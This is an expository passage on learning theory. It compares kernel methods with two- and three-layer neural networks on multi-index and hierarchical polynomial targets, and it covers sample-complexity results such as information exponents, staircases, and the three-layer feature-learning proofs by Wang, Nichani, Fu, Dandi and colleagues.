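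### A deeper kernel has the same limit

For inputs on a sphere or cube, the kernel of a very wide fully connected network in the lazy regime depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, whatever the network's depth. Adding layers changes the kernel but not this property, so the counting argument still applies.

In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) proved that the kernels of deep and shallow ReLU networks can represent essentially the same functions when inputs lie on a sphere in d-dimensional space, with d fixed. The functions a kernel can represent depend on how quickly its weight on polynomials of degree k falls as k grows. If only the last layer trains, the weight falls as k^(−d−2) at every depth. If all layers train in the lazy regime, it falls as k^(−d), again at every depth. The only difference is that the simplest two-layer kernels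 miss either the odd or the even high degrees, which a small modification corrects.

The calculation behind this is short. Let u be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Passing both inputs through a wide random ReLU layer changes their similarity from u to

ρ(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π.

For two nearly identical inputs, u = 1 − t with t small, and ρ(1 − t) is approximately 1 − t + 0.3t^(3/2). Applying ρ again gives approximately 1 − t + 0.6t^(3/2). The extra layer doubles the coefficient of the last term but leaves the power 3/2 unchanged, and only the power determines how fast the weights fall.

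Depth does enlarge the set of functions a kernel can represent if the neurons are step functions, which output only zero or one. But gradient descent cannot train the inner weights of such a network, because their gradient is zero. The proof also does not show whether depth helps the kernels of convolutional networks.

Bietti and Bach tested fully connected kernels on two sets of small images, with 50,000 training examples each. When only the last layer was trained, going from two layers to five raised accuracy from 98.60 to 98.65 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 90.75 to 90.88 percent on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. A fully connected network in the lazy regime therefore gains almost nothing from depth.

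### What a two-layer network gains by finding a direction

Suppose the target is f(x) = g(u·x), a multi-index model with a single hidden direction u. A kernel method has to learn g as a polynomial in all d coordinates, while a two-layer network can turn its first-layer weights toward u. The network needs nearly all of its examples to find u, because once some neurons point along u, it only has to fit a function of one variable, and the number of examples this takes does not depend on d.

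The number of examples needed depends on the training procedure. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one new example and then discards it. A neuron's starting overlap with u is about 1/√d, and the average gradient along u is proportional to that overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1, where ℓ is the information exponent. Each example also pushes the weights in a random direction, by much more than the average gradient does.

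Let each random push along u have size one. After T steps, the signal adds up to about T·d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), while the random pushes partly cancel and add up to about √T. The signal is larger only when T exceeds d^(ℓ−1). For ℓ = 3 and d = 100, both sums are about 100 after 10,000 steps. Until then, the random pushes lengthen the weight vector equally in all directions, so its overlap with u stays near 1/√d.

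Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues derived this rate in 2021 for a version of SGD that takes very small steps and rescales the weights to a fixed length after each one. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that ordinary one-pass SGD also needs at least about d^(ℓ−1) examples, or about d if ℓ is one or two. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a bounded target, and a loss that rewards correlation between the prediction and the label. For example, the bounded target z²·exp(−z²), with z = u·x, has an information exponent of four because its degree-two part is exactly zero. One-pass SGD therefore needs at least about a million examples to learn it at d = 100.

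Barzilai and Shamir extended the bound to deep networks whose first layer is much narrower than d, provided that rare examples do not dominate the gradients. Extra layers do not help such a network because they receive only the first layer's output, which contains almost no information about u.

A target with a low information exponent can still be hard to learn. The function sin(u·x) has information exponent one, but when u has length √d, the function oscillates so quickly that the average gradient is exponentially small. Barzilai and Shamir proved that a two-layer network of moderate width makes almost no progress on this target in exp(d^(1/3)) steps of one-pass SGD, even if its neurons compute sines.

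### Reusing examples

Practitioners usually go through their training data many times. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that using the same examples just twice can remove the barrier set by the information exponent.

The label y = z³ − 3z has information exponent three. The average of y·z is zero, so the first gradient step contains almost no signal about u. But that step shifts the neuron's weights toward or away from each training example by an amount that depends on the example's label. When the network processes the same example again, the neuron's input therefore contains a term proportional to y. The neuron's nonlinearity turns this term into higher powers of y, so the second gradient step includes terms such as y³·x. The average of y³·z is 324, which gives a strong signal along u. This doesn't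 happen when every step uses new examples, because the weights don't yet depend on the new labels.

In simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron gained a clear overlap with u in two steps when it reused its examples, but learned nothing when every step used new ones. Both procedures failed on z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which takes the same value at z and −z. Any transformation of its label has the same symmetry, so the average product of the transformed label with z is always zero. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues proved that no fixed number of gradient steps can find the direction of such a target when the number of examples is proportional to d.

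Theorists therefore use a second measure, the generative exponent, which is the lowest Hermite degree that gives a signal after the most helpful transformation of the label. It is one for z³ − 3z, two for z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and never more than two for any polynomial. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network can learn polynomials of several hidden directions, including even polynomials, from about d examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. The loss function supplies the transformation of the label. For example, the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, in effect clips large labels at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues assume that the chosen loss gives a degree-two signal in every hidden direction.

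Training updates the first layer and then the output weights. Near the start, each first-layer step approximately multiplies a neuron's weights by a matrix computed from the data, which scales some directions more than others. Suppose the multipliers are 1 and 0.8 for two hidden directions and at most 0.5 for directions that contain only noise. After ten steps, the noise has shrunk to about 0.001 of its original size and the weaker hidden direction to 0.11. After 50 steps, the weaker hidden direction has shrunk to about 0.00001, and all the neurons point the same way. First-layer training must therefore last long enough to shrink the noise but stop before the weaker direction is lost. The number of steps grows with the dimension d because a random start contains more noise in higher dimensions.

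These results replaced the 2021–2023 view that the information exponent describes how hard a target is for gradient descent. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the requirement only to about d^(ℓ/2). Barzilai and Shamir's bound still holds, but only for one-pass training.

### Staircases: when one term reveals the next

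In a target with several hidden parts, learning one part can make another easier to find. Abbe and colleagues described this in 2021 as the staircase property. A standard example with ±1 inputs is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the learner does not know which three of the d coordinates matter.

Suppose a neuron starts with small weights, about 0.1 each when d = 100, and its activation function has linear, quadratic and cubic parts. The linear part includes w₁x₁, which correlates directly with the first term of f, so w₁ grows. The quadratic part includes 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, so the signal for increasing w₂ is proportional to 2w₁, which rises from 0.2 to 2 as w₁ grows to 1. The cubic part includes 6w₁w₂w₃x₁x₂x₃, so the signal for w₃ from the last term of f is proportional to 6w₁w₂, which rises from 0.06 to 6 once w₁ and w₂ reach 1. Gradient descent therefore finds x₁, then x₂, then x₃. If the target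 were only x₁x₂x₃, all three weights would start with a signal of 0.06.

Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target, roughly, as the largest number of new coordinates the learner must find at once. The leap is one for the staircase and three for x₁x₂x₃ alone. As Zhang and colleagues summarize these results, a two-layer network can learn a target of leap L from about d^L examples, so about d are enough for the staircase.

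A kernel method does not benefit from this order. With d = 100 and 100,000 examples, the degree limit lets it learn x₁ and x₁x₂ but not x₁x₂x₃, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Learning the last term takes more than d³ examples, and each further step multiplies that number by d.

Although the staircase looks hierarchical, the network learns it in successive stages of training within a single hidden layer, and no layer has to compute with another's output. Staircases whose steps are themselves nonlinear features are harder to learn. The product target of Ren and colleagues is of this kind, and networks of constant depth fail on it. Reusing examples reduces the need for a staircase. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues gave targets with two hidden directions for which one-pass training finds only one direction, while a network that reuses its examples finds both. But some targets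 still have a staircase structure after every transformation of the label, and Zhang and colleagues exclude these because they do not know whether their result extends to them.

### An advantage under every input distribution

All of these comparisons assume a particular input distribution, such as Gaussian or uniform ±1 inputs, so feature learning might do better only because the distribution suits it. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) addresses this concern with a class of targets that a two-layer ReLU network learns under every input distribution.

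Each input in the construction consists of m blocks of m² bits, or d = m³ bits in all. Each block has a hidden rule that requires certain bits to be one and others to be zero. The label is +1 if the input satisfies the rule of at least one block, and −1 otherwise.

The comparison is with any feature map fixed in advance, followed by a linear rule. A theorem that Barzilai takes from earlier work shows that a map that can represent every target in the class needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0. The network reaches any chosen expected error ε below ¼ after a number of arithmetic operations of at most

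exp(O(m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε))).

The exponent grows roughly as m^(2/3) for the network and as m for the fixed map. A network that trains within R operations learns a class for which every fixed map needs at least R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))) features, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of R.

The advantage appears only for very large problems. If we ignore ε and set both unknown constants to one, m^(2/3)·log²m falls below m only when m passes about 24 million. The network's running time also grows faster than any power of d. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the lower bound applies to maps that represent every target exactly, while the network may make errors on a fraction ε of inputs.

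The network's neurons form m groups, and each group receives only the bits of one block and their negations, so the architecture already contains the division into blocks. Training changes the hidden layer in a single step that moves every weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. During this step, the algorithm adds separate random noise to each neuron's offset for every example. It then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights.

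The noise causes a few neurons to respond to only a small group of positive examples. The step raises such a neuron's weight on every bit value that appears in the group, so the neuron in effect counts how many values in a new input never appeared in the group. If all the examples in the group satisfied a block's rule, any value that breaks the rule never appeared in the group, so a low count suggests that the new input satisfies the rule too. The output layer then combines such neurons into the final answer. These neurons are extremely rare, so the network must be enormously wide.

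Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation, but the theorem shows that the separation does not depend on a special input distribution. Because the construction uses a single hidden layer, its gain over fixed features does not come from depth.

### Targets with a few hidden directions are poor tests of depth

For the target z³ − 3z with Gaussian inputs, the requirements of the different learners are as follows.

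| Learner | Examples needed | At d = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, including lazy fully connected networks of any depth | more than d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Two-layer network, each example used once | about d² | 10,000 |
| Two-layer network, examples reused | about d | 100 |
| Lower limit for any method | about d | 100 |

The whole 10,000-fold reduction comes from feature learning in a two-layer network, so a deep network that beat the kernel method here would not show an advantage of depth. A deeper network could improve on the two-layer one by at most constant or slowly growing factors, because no method can find an unknown direction in d dimensions from far fewer than d examples. For the same reason, Dandi and colleagues (2025) consider multi-index models poor benchmarks for depth.

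Some multi-index targets remain hard for two-layer networks, such as those with a generative exponent above two. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a broad family of efficient algorithms needs about d^(k/2) examples to learn a target with generative exponent k, so extra layers would probably not help much on these.

The word "hierarchical" can also mislead. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied targets of the form

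f(x) = a₁g₁(w₁·x) + a₂g₂(w₂·x) + …,

where the strength a_k falls as k^(−γ). Here the hierarchy is only a ranking of directions by strength. The k-th direction becomes detectable at about k^(2γ)·d examples, so with γ = 1 the tenth takes 100 times as many as the first. The error stays level for a while and then drops abruptly as each new direction appears. A two-layer network trained in two stages achieves the best possible rate on these targets. A learning curve with plateaus and sudden drops is therefore not evidence that a network has built features in layers.

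A fair test of depth needs a target that is also hard for a two-layer network that learns features. One option is a target whose intermediate feature is a nonlinear function of many inputs, such as a sum of many products, so that the output depends on more than a few directions in input space.

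## How does a third layer let a network learn a nonlinear intermediate feature?

The simplest targets with a nonlinear intermediate feature have the form h(x) = g(p(x)). Here p is a polynomial of degree k in d Gaussian inputs, g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable, and p(x) is the intermediate feature. If k = 1, p is a weighted sum, and a two-layer network can learn the target by finding one direction. A third layer can help only when k ≥ 2.

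For an example with d = 100 and k = q = 2, let

p(x) = (x₁² + … + x₅₀² − x₅₁² − … − x₁₀₀²) / √200 and g(z) = z + z² − 1.

The feature p compares the squared lengths of two halves of the input, and it has mean zero and variance one. The target h = p + p² − 1 is a degree-four polynomial.

Guarantees for two-layer networks, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, cover targets that depend on a few hidden directions. In the example, each of the 100 inputs contributes 1 percent of the variance of p, so no small set of directions determines the target.

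### Recovering the feature from the labels

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network that squeezes its input into a single number z and then computes a function of z:

z = u · σ₁(Vx + b₁)

output = z + c · σ₂(az + b₂).

The first layer has random weights V and offsets b₁, which never change. Its activation σ₁ is a polynomial of degree k, so each neuron computes a random degree-k polynomial of the inputs. The vectors u and a together make up the second layer's weights, and c is the last layer.

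Training has two stages. At the start c is zero, so the output is z, and gradient descent adjusts u to make z match the labels. This is a linear fit on fixed random features. With slightly more than d^k neurons, the features can combine into any polynomial of degree k, so z approaches the best degree-k approximation to h. The second stage freezes u and trains c by gradient descent on new examples, which fits a function of the single variable z.

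In the example, z becomes the best quadratic approximation to p + p² − 1. The first term, p, is already quadratic. Multiplying out p² gives mostly terms that combine two different inputs, such as (x₁² − 1)(x₂² − 1). These have Hermite degree four, and no quadratic function correlates with them. Only the square of each input's own term has a quadratic part, and these parts add up to 0.28·s(x), where

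s(x) = (x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² − 100) / √200

has variance one and is uncorrelated with p. The first stage therefore produces z = p + 0.28s, whose correlation with p is 0.96. The network has found the intermediate feature almost exactly, although no training example contained it.

The last layer can now use z in place of p. If one treats p and s as Gaussian, the best function of z explains about 88 percent of the variance of h. The best quadratic function of x, which is all a kernel method learns until it has enough examples for degree four, explains 35 percent. The 12 percent that z misses comes from the unwanted term 0.28s, and more data would not remove it. This error shrinks as the dimension grows, because the coefficient of s is 2√2/√d. At d = 10,000 the coefficient is 0.03 and the last layer misses only about 0.1 percent of the variance.

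Wang and colleagues point out that each stage on its own is a kernel method. The first learns a degree-k polynomial in d variables, and the second learns a function of one variable. The whole procedure is not a kernel method, because the features in the second stage depend on the labels used in the first.

### Why the low-degree part is nearly a multiple of p

Recovering p depends on its distribution being close to Gaussian. In the example, p is a sum of 100 independent terms of similar size, so the central limit theorem applies.

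If z is a Gaussian variable, the average of z·g(z) equals the average of the derivative g′(z). This is Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts. If p is nearly Gaussian, the correlation between p and the label g(p) is therefore close to the average of g′(z). In the example, g′(z) = 1 + 2z, which averages to one.

The network must also avoid learning other polynomials of degree k or lower. Let r be one that is uncorrelated with p. For most choices of r, p and r are nearly jointly Gaussian, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. The label depends only on p, so it is nearly uncorrelated with r. The best degree-k approximation to the label is therefore p times the average of g′(z), plus an error of order 1/√d. The term 0.28s in the example is this error. It appears because s, though uncorrelated with p, is not quite independent of it and has a small correlation with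 p².

Wang and colleagues use this argument as intuition and prove the result by expanding g(p(x)) into products of monomials. Their proof requires p to be a sum of about d independent pieces, each depending on at most k directions of its own, with no piece dominating. The sum x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ + …, suitably scaled, is an example with k = 3. They conjecture that the result holds for any p whose terms all have degree k and whose distribution is close to Gaussian.

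The argument fails when there are only a few pieces. If p contained eight squares, four with each sign, the unwanted term would be as large as p itself. But the target would then depend on only eight directions, a case two-layer networks handle well.

### From d⁴ examples to d²

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, had already proved a version of this result for quadratic p, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Their training procedure takes only one gradient step on the second layer before it trains the last one. The second-layer weights start at zero, so after the step every neuron in that layer computes a function of the same quantity,

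φ(x′) = the average over training inputs x of h(x)·K(x, x′),

up to a scaling factor. K(x, x′) measures how similar the first layer's outputs are for the two inputs. The value φ(x′) is high when x′ resembles inputs with high labels.

This averaging multiplies the degree-ℓ part of the label by roughly d^(−ℓ), which at d = 100 is 0.0001 for degree two and 0.00000001 for degree four. This leaves mainly the degree-two part, which is nearly a multiple of p. Kernel regression with the same K has to reverse this shrinking to fit the whole label. The three-layer network only has to rescale φ, and its last layer then rebuilds the high-degree parts as a function of φ.

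A finite sample makes φ noisy. The signal has size d⁻², and the noise can be as large as 1/√n, so the proof requires about d⁴ examples.

Wang and colleagues lowered this to about d² examples for quadratic features, which matches the information-theoretic minimum. They run many gradient steps on the second layer to fit the best quadratic function to the labels, and a quadratic function of d variables has only about d²/2 coefficients. For features of degree k, their theorem requires about d^k examples, compared with about d^(kq) for a kernel method. Some later papers, including Dandi and colleagues (2025), mistakenly swap the two results, crediting d⁴ to Wang and colleagues and d² to Nichani and colleagues.

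The table shows these rates for quadratic features at d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Degree q of g | Kernel method, d^(2q) | Three layers, one gradient step, d⁴ | Three layers, many steps, d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 million | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 trillion | 100 million | 10,000 |

For q = 2, the one-step guarantee is no better than a kernel method's rate. Its advantage begins at q = 3 and grows with q, because the number of examples needed to find p does not depend on how complicated g is.

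The factor of 10,000 between the kernel method and the best three-layer result in the first row overstates the gap. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,151 coefficients and a general polynomial of degree four has 4.6 million, so a ratio of about 900 is more realistic. The number of examples also depends on the accuracy. The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires d^(k+3α) examples to reach a squared error of about d^(−α). For an error of 0.1 at d = 100 and k = 2, α is one half and the theorem requires 10 million examples. The d² rate applies when d is large and the target error shrinks slowly as d grows.

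### Targets with several features

The average of g′(z) must not be zero, so g needs a linear component. If g(z) = z² − 1 in the example, the label no longer contains p itself, and its quadratic part is just 0.28s, where s is the squared length of the whole input. The first stage would then learn s, which is uncorrelated with p. Transforming the labels helps a two-layer network with some targets, but it does not help here because the label is the same for p and −p.

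The degree-four part of the label, which is nearly p² − 1, still contains information about p. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) uses this part to learn targets g(p₁(x), …, p_r(x)) with r different quadratic features, where r is much smaller than d.

With several features, a linear component in g can keep the network from learning them all. If the target is p₁ + p₂ + p₁p₂, the strongest signal in the label is p₁ + p₂, and after one gradient step all the second-layer neurons would mainly represent this sum. The network would then have lost the difference between the two features, which the product p₁p₂ also depends on. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the quadratic part of the label is close to zero, for instance because it was subtracted beforehand. They also assume that the second derivatives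 of g, averaged over Gaussian inputs, give a signal for every feature. The sum p₁² + … + p_r², shifted to have mean zero, meets both conditions.

The second-layer neurons start with small random weights, and their activation is quadratic near zero. One gradient step then multiplies each neuron's weights by a matrix whose entries are label-weighted averages of the products of pairs of first-layer outputs. A two-layer network finds several directions in the same way, but with inputs in place of first-layer outputs. Because the features p₁, …, p_r are jointly nearly Gaussian, they play the role that weighted sums of the inputs play in a multi-index model. Different neurons end up with different mixtures of the features, so together they span all of them.

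Fu and colleagues proved that about d⁴ examples are enough, compared with d^(2q) for a kernel method. This is close to the best possible rate for any method that learns features in one gradient step, because the useful signal has degree four. When q = 2, it is no better than the kernel rate, as with the d⁴ result of Nichani and colleagues.

Once the network has learned the features, it can reuse them for a second task with a different g but the same p₁, …, p_r. Only the last layer then needs new training, and the number of additional examples depends on r and q but not on d. With a suitable first task, this number grows like r^q, which is 81 for three features and a polynomial of degree four, ignoring constants. This resembles training a large network on one task and adapting it to another with little data.

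The guarantee is of little use at practical sizes. Its error bound includes the term r^(q+2)/d^(1/6), which, with r = 3, q = 4 and constants set to one, falls below one only when d exceeds 10¹⁷. The theorem also requires about d⁶ first-layer neurons, or a trillion at d = 100. Fu and colleagues present their simulations as confirming the theorem, but the simulations used 20,000 first-layer neurons in at most 32 dimensions, and d⁶ is about a billion at d = 32. The mechanism may therefore work under much milder conditions than the proof requires.

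### Proofs that two layers fail

The results above compare three-layer networks with kernel methods, and with the guarantees that happen to exist for two-layer networks. They do not show that a well-trained two-layer network would fail. It could certainly represent the target in the example. The identity

x₁²x₂² = [(x₁ + x₂)⁴ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ − 2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴] / 12

turns each product of two squares into fourth powers of weighted sums, so about 10,000 neurons that compute fourth powers, and 100 that compute squares, reproduce h exactly. Nichani and colleagues conjectured that two-layer networks need a number of examples that grows as a power of d proportional to q, but they did not prove it.

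Proofs that do cover two-layer networks use a target that no two-layer network of moderate size can approximate well, so no algorithm can train one to do so. They then show that gradient descent succeeds with a stronger network. The target can't be a polynomial of fixed low degree, for the reason just given, so these proofs use functions with a sharp edge or a kink.

In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) used a function that equals one inside a ball around the origin, with radius between 1 and 2, and zero outside it. Their stronger network has one hidden layer of random neurons, which stay fixed during training, and clips its output to between zero and one. It has only two layers of weights, so its advantage comes from the extra nonlinearity at the output. Clipping makes the task much easier because the weighted sum of the neurons only has to be at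 least one inside the ball and at most zero outside it, except near the boundary.

Safran and Lee proved that gradient descent on the output weights can reach any desired accuracy using numbers of neurons, examples and steps that are polynomial in d. They also proved two lower bounds for ordinary two-layer networks. Under an input distribution that often produces very distant points, every network of less than exponential width has a squared error of at least a constant times 1/d⁴, however it is trained. At d = 100 this is 0.00000001 times that constant, so a two-layer network might still be accurate enough for most purposes. Under a distribution with bounded inputs, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes cannot get the squared error below 1/400 without a very long running time.

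Safran and Lee's positive result is also far from practical. Their theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ neurons and roughly the cube of that number of examples, about 10⁴⁹, though they did not try to reduce the constants. Nichani and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows as d³⁶.

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, studied the target ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. This target falls linearly from one at the origin to zero at distance one and stays zero beyond that. In their network, too, one block of neurons reduces the input to a single number F(x), and a second block computes a function of F(x). Unlike Safran and Lee, they trained both blocks together. The two-layer lower bound comes from earlier work and applies only when the required error is below about 1/d⁶ and, again, many inputs are far from the origin.

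Training works partly because of symmetry. The first block's weights start out evenly spread over all directions, and the average response of ReLU neurons with such weights is exactly proportional to ‖x‖. A very wide network therefore has the right intermediate feature before training begins. To show that training does not destroy this feature, Ren, Zhou and Ge split the loss into two parts, one measuring how well the second block would do with a perfect feature and the other measuring how far F(x) is from a multiple of ‖x‖. They proved that the gradients of the two parts barely interfere. Their analysis follows the exact average loss over all possible inputs in continuous time, so it does not establish how many examples training needs.

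Nichani and colleagues proved a separation in which training has to find the feature. Their target is ReLU(p(x)) minus a constant, where p is, up to scale and rotation, the same comparison of two halves of the input as in the example above. The learner does not know which directions belong to which half. Their one-step procedure learns this target from about d⁴ examples, up to an error of order d^(−1/6). A two-layer network with squared error ε must have either a width or a largest weight of at least about

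(dε)^(C/√ε)

for some constant C. Gradient descent with a stable step size would need a very long time to build such large weights.

For a fixed error ε, this bound is a power of d, with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks. It exceeds every power of d only if the error falls as d grows. At the error the three-layer theorem guarantees, the exponent grows like d^(1/12), which is 1.5 at d = 100 and 2 at d = 4,096. The gap between two and three layers therefore exists in the limit of large d but could be modest at ordinary sizes.

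Adding a third layer has little downside in at least one setting. Parkinson and colleagues proved that any function that is easy to learn at depth two is also easy to learn at depth three, though their comparison leaves out training.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Training one layer at a time makes the proofs possible. Each stage of Wang and colleagues' method freezes the other weights, which leaves a convex problem with no bad local minima, so gradient descent is sure to succeed. Practitioners train all the layers together, and Wang and colleagues tested this by training every weight at once with the Adam optimizer for d between 16 and 40. They used a cubic feature, the sum of (x_i³ − 3x_i)/√6 over all inputs with random signs and a factor of 1/√d, and made g proportional to z³.

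The test error fell close to zero at about d³ examples, and the correlation between z and the true feature approached one at the same point. At d = 40, d³ is 64,000, while a kernel method's rate of d⁹ is about 260 trillion. The network had d² first-layer neurons, fewer than the d³ that the theorem requires. So neither the layerwise schedule nor the very large width was essential in this experiment. But the dimensions were small, and the network was designed to pass its input through a single number, which suits a target with a single intermediate feature.

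The main theorems of Nichani, Wang, Fu and their colleagues keep the first layer random. Nichani and colleagues left open the question of what training the first layer would add, because it was difficult. Dandi and colleagues addressed it for targets in which the number of features shrinks from stage to stage.

Wang and colleagues also choose the activation σ₁ to be a polynomial of the same degree k as the hidden feature, so someone using the method would have to know or guess k. The matching degree is probably a convenience of the proof, because a random-feature model trained on about d^k examples learns little above degree k whatever its activation.

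The most restrictive assumption is about the inputs. Wang and colleagues require independent Gaussian inputs, and Fu and colleagues use a uniform distribution on a sphere, which is very similar in high dimensions. If one input coordinate were much larger than the others, or if many were correlated, p could be far from Gaussian, and the low-degree part of the label could then contain other features besides p.

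Nichani and colleagues also have a more general theorem, which applies to any inputs that have mean zero and rarely take extreme values. It bounds the error of their three-layer network by terms that include the distance between the target and the nearest smooth function of φ, where φ is the label-weighted average of similarities. On real data, one could compute φ directly and check whether the label is close to a function of it. They suggested trying this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but did not report a result.

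## What happens when each layer shrinks the problem for the next?

Unlike the three-layer results above, the analysis by Dandi and colleagues (2025) covers training of the first layer. In the target functions they study, the number of relevant quantities falls in stages, for example from 10,000 inputs to 100 features to a single number. Each trained layer leaves a smaller problem for the next, because once the network has found the 100 features, it no longer has to search among functions of 10,000 inputs.

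### From many inputs to one number

The basic target is

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = [a₁P(z₁) + … + a_mP(z_m)] / √m and z = Wx.

The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates. W has m = d^ε rows, with ε between 0 and 1. The rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and each entry of z is a sum of the inputs weighted by one row. The polynomial P has degree k and acts on each entry of z separately. The weights a₁, …, a_m are random, and g is a function of one variable. Dandi and colleagues call this a single-index Gaussian hierarchical target, because the label depends on a single nonlinear feature, h. In the multi-index version, g combines a fixed number of such features, each with its own W, a and P.

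If m were fixed, f would be an ordinary multi-index model, and a two-layer network could learn it. Here m grows with d, so the problem that remains after finding the directions in W is smaller but still high-dimensional.

The main example has ε = 1/2 and P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z). The outer function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. At d = 10,000, W has 100 rows and h is a sum of 100 terms, which makes h nearly Gaussian.

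### Three learners on the same target

A kernel method has to treat f as a polynomial in all 10,000 inputs. The lowest-degree part of f is quadratic, so by the degree limit a kernel method does no better than guessing until it has about d² examples, or 100 million. It needs about d³ examples, or one trillion, to learn the cubic part.

A two-layer network can start learning from far fewer examples. W has d × m entries, which is one million, and about that many examples should be enough to find its 100 directions. The first-layer neurons then compute random mixtures of z₁, …, z₁₀₀. Fitting the output weights becomes a random-feature problem with 100 inputs instead of 10,000, so the cubic part takes about 100³ examples, which is again one million.

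At that point the two-layer network stalls. Because tanh is odd and h is nearly Gaussian, tanh(h) splits into a multiple of h, a multiple of the third Hermite polynomial of h, and higher odd terms. The network has already learned h, which has degree three in z. The third Hermite term consists mainly of products of three different P(z_i), each of degree at least two, so its degree in z is at least six. Learning a degree-six term in 100 inputs takes about 100⁶ = d³ examples, or one trillion.

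A three-layer network avoids the stall because its second layer can recover h from the labels, as in the previous section. The last layer then needs few additional examples to learn tanh.

| Learner | What it learns | Examples | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | quadratic part | d² | 100 million |
| Kernel method | cubic part | d³ | 1 trillion |
| Two-layer network | cubic part | d^1.5 | 1 million |
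| Two-layer network | degree-six part | d³ | 1 trillion |
| Three-layer network | whole target | d^1.5 | 1 million |

Only the kernel rows rest on a general theorem. The argument that the two-layer network stalls is heuristic, and it assumes that training leaves the first layer as an unstructured mixture of the hidden directions. No theorem here rules out a two-layer network whose first layer becomes better organized.

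The counts also do not measure how much accuracy the third layer adds. If h has variance one, the best multiple of h already explains 93 percent of the variance of tanh(h), so the third layer accounts for the other 7 percent. If h varies so much that tanh acts almost like a step between −1 and 1, the best multiple explains only 64 percent, and the third layer accounts for the other 36 percent.

The gap also depends on the number of hidden directions. With ε = 1/4 and d = 10,000, there are only 10. The three-layer network then needs about d^1.25, or 100,000, examples, while the two-layer network learns the degree-six part with one million. In general, the three-layer network needs the larger of d^(1+ε) examples, to find W, and d^(kε), to find h. The two are equal in the main example, so the error falls in a single drop. With ε = 0.8 and k = 3, the network would find W with d^1.8 examples but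 h only with d^2.4.

### What the main theorem proves

Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result for a network trained one layer at a time.

1. The first layer takes a number of gradient steps that grows only as a power of log d. Each step uses a new batch of slightly more than d^(1+ε) examples.
2. The second layer restarts and takes one large gradient step on slightly more than d^(kε) new examples. Its output is then a multiple of h, up to an error that vanishes as d grows.
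3. The last layer fits the labels by ridge regression. The number of examples for this can grow as slowly as any small power of d.

The first stage amplifies each neuron's component in the hidden directions, much as in the two-layer networks of Zhang and colleagues. The quadratic part of the label depends on the squared length of z, so each step enlarges that component relative to the rest of the neuron. At d = 10,000, the component starts at about a tenth of the neuron's length.

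The theorem assumes that all the weights a_i equal one because every hidden direction then grows at the same rate, which keeps the neurons evenly spread over all 100. With unequal weights, the neurons would align more with the directions that have the largest weights, as in the two-layer networks that train for too long. Dandi and colleagues expect such a network to recover W anyway, but the uneven neurons would complicate the analysis of the second layer.

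Dandi and colleagues precondition the single gradient step in the second stage by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how the first-layer features vary together. The result is essentially the prediction of a ridge regression of the labels on those features. An ordinary gradient step would need d^(2kε) examples, as in the one-step analysis of Nichani and colleagues. In the main example that is d³, which is also the number the two-layer network needs to learn its next term, so most of the predicted advantage depends on the preconditioning or on taking many ordinary steps. Dandi and colleagues compare this preconditioning to the Adam optimizer, but Adam only rescales each weight separately.

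The remaining assumptions concern the target and the network. The outer function g must have a linear part, as in the results of Wang and colleagues. P must have a quadratic part, which drives the amplification, and no linear part. A linear part would add a single weighted sum of the inputs to the label, and all the neurons would tend to align with it. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and must meet a sign condition so that neurons move toward the hidden directions rather than away from them.

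Finally, g must have no Hermite components of degree two through k. The function g(z) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3) meets this condition for k = 3, but tanh does not, because it has a third-degree component. The theorem therefore does not cover the tanh example used to illustrate it, and the claim that three layers learn that example from on the order of d^1.5 samples rests on the counting argument and simulations. Dandi and colleagues regard the condition as a side effect of setting all a_i to one.

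The proof also uses wide hidden layers, with slightly more than d^(kε) neurons in each. At d = 10,000, that is over a million neurons per layer and over a trillion weights between the two layers. The researchers expect a much narrower second hidden layer to be enough.

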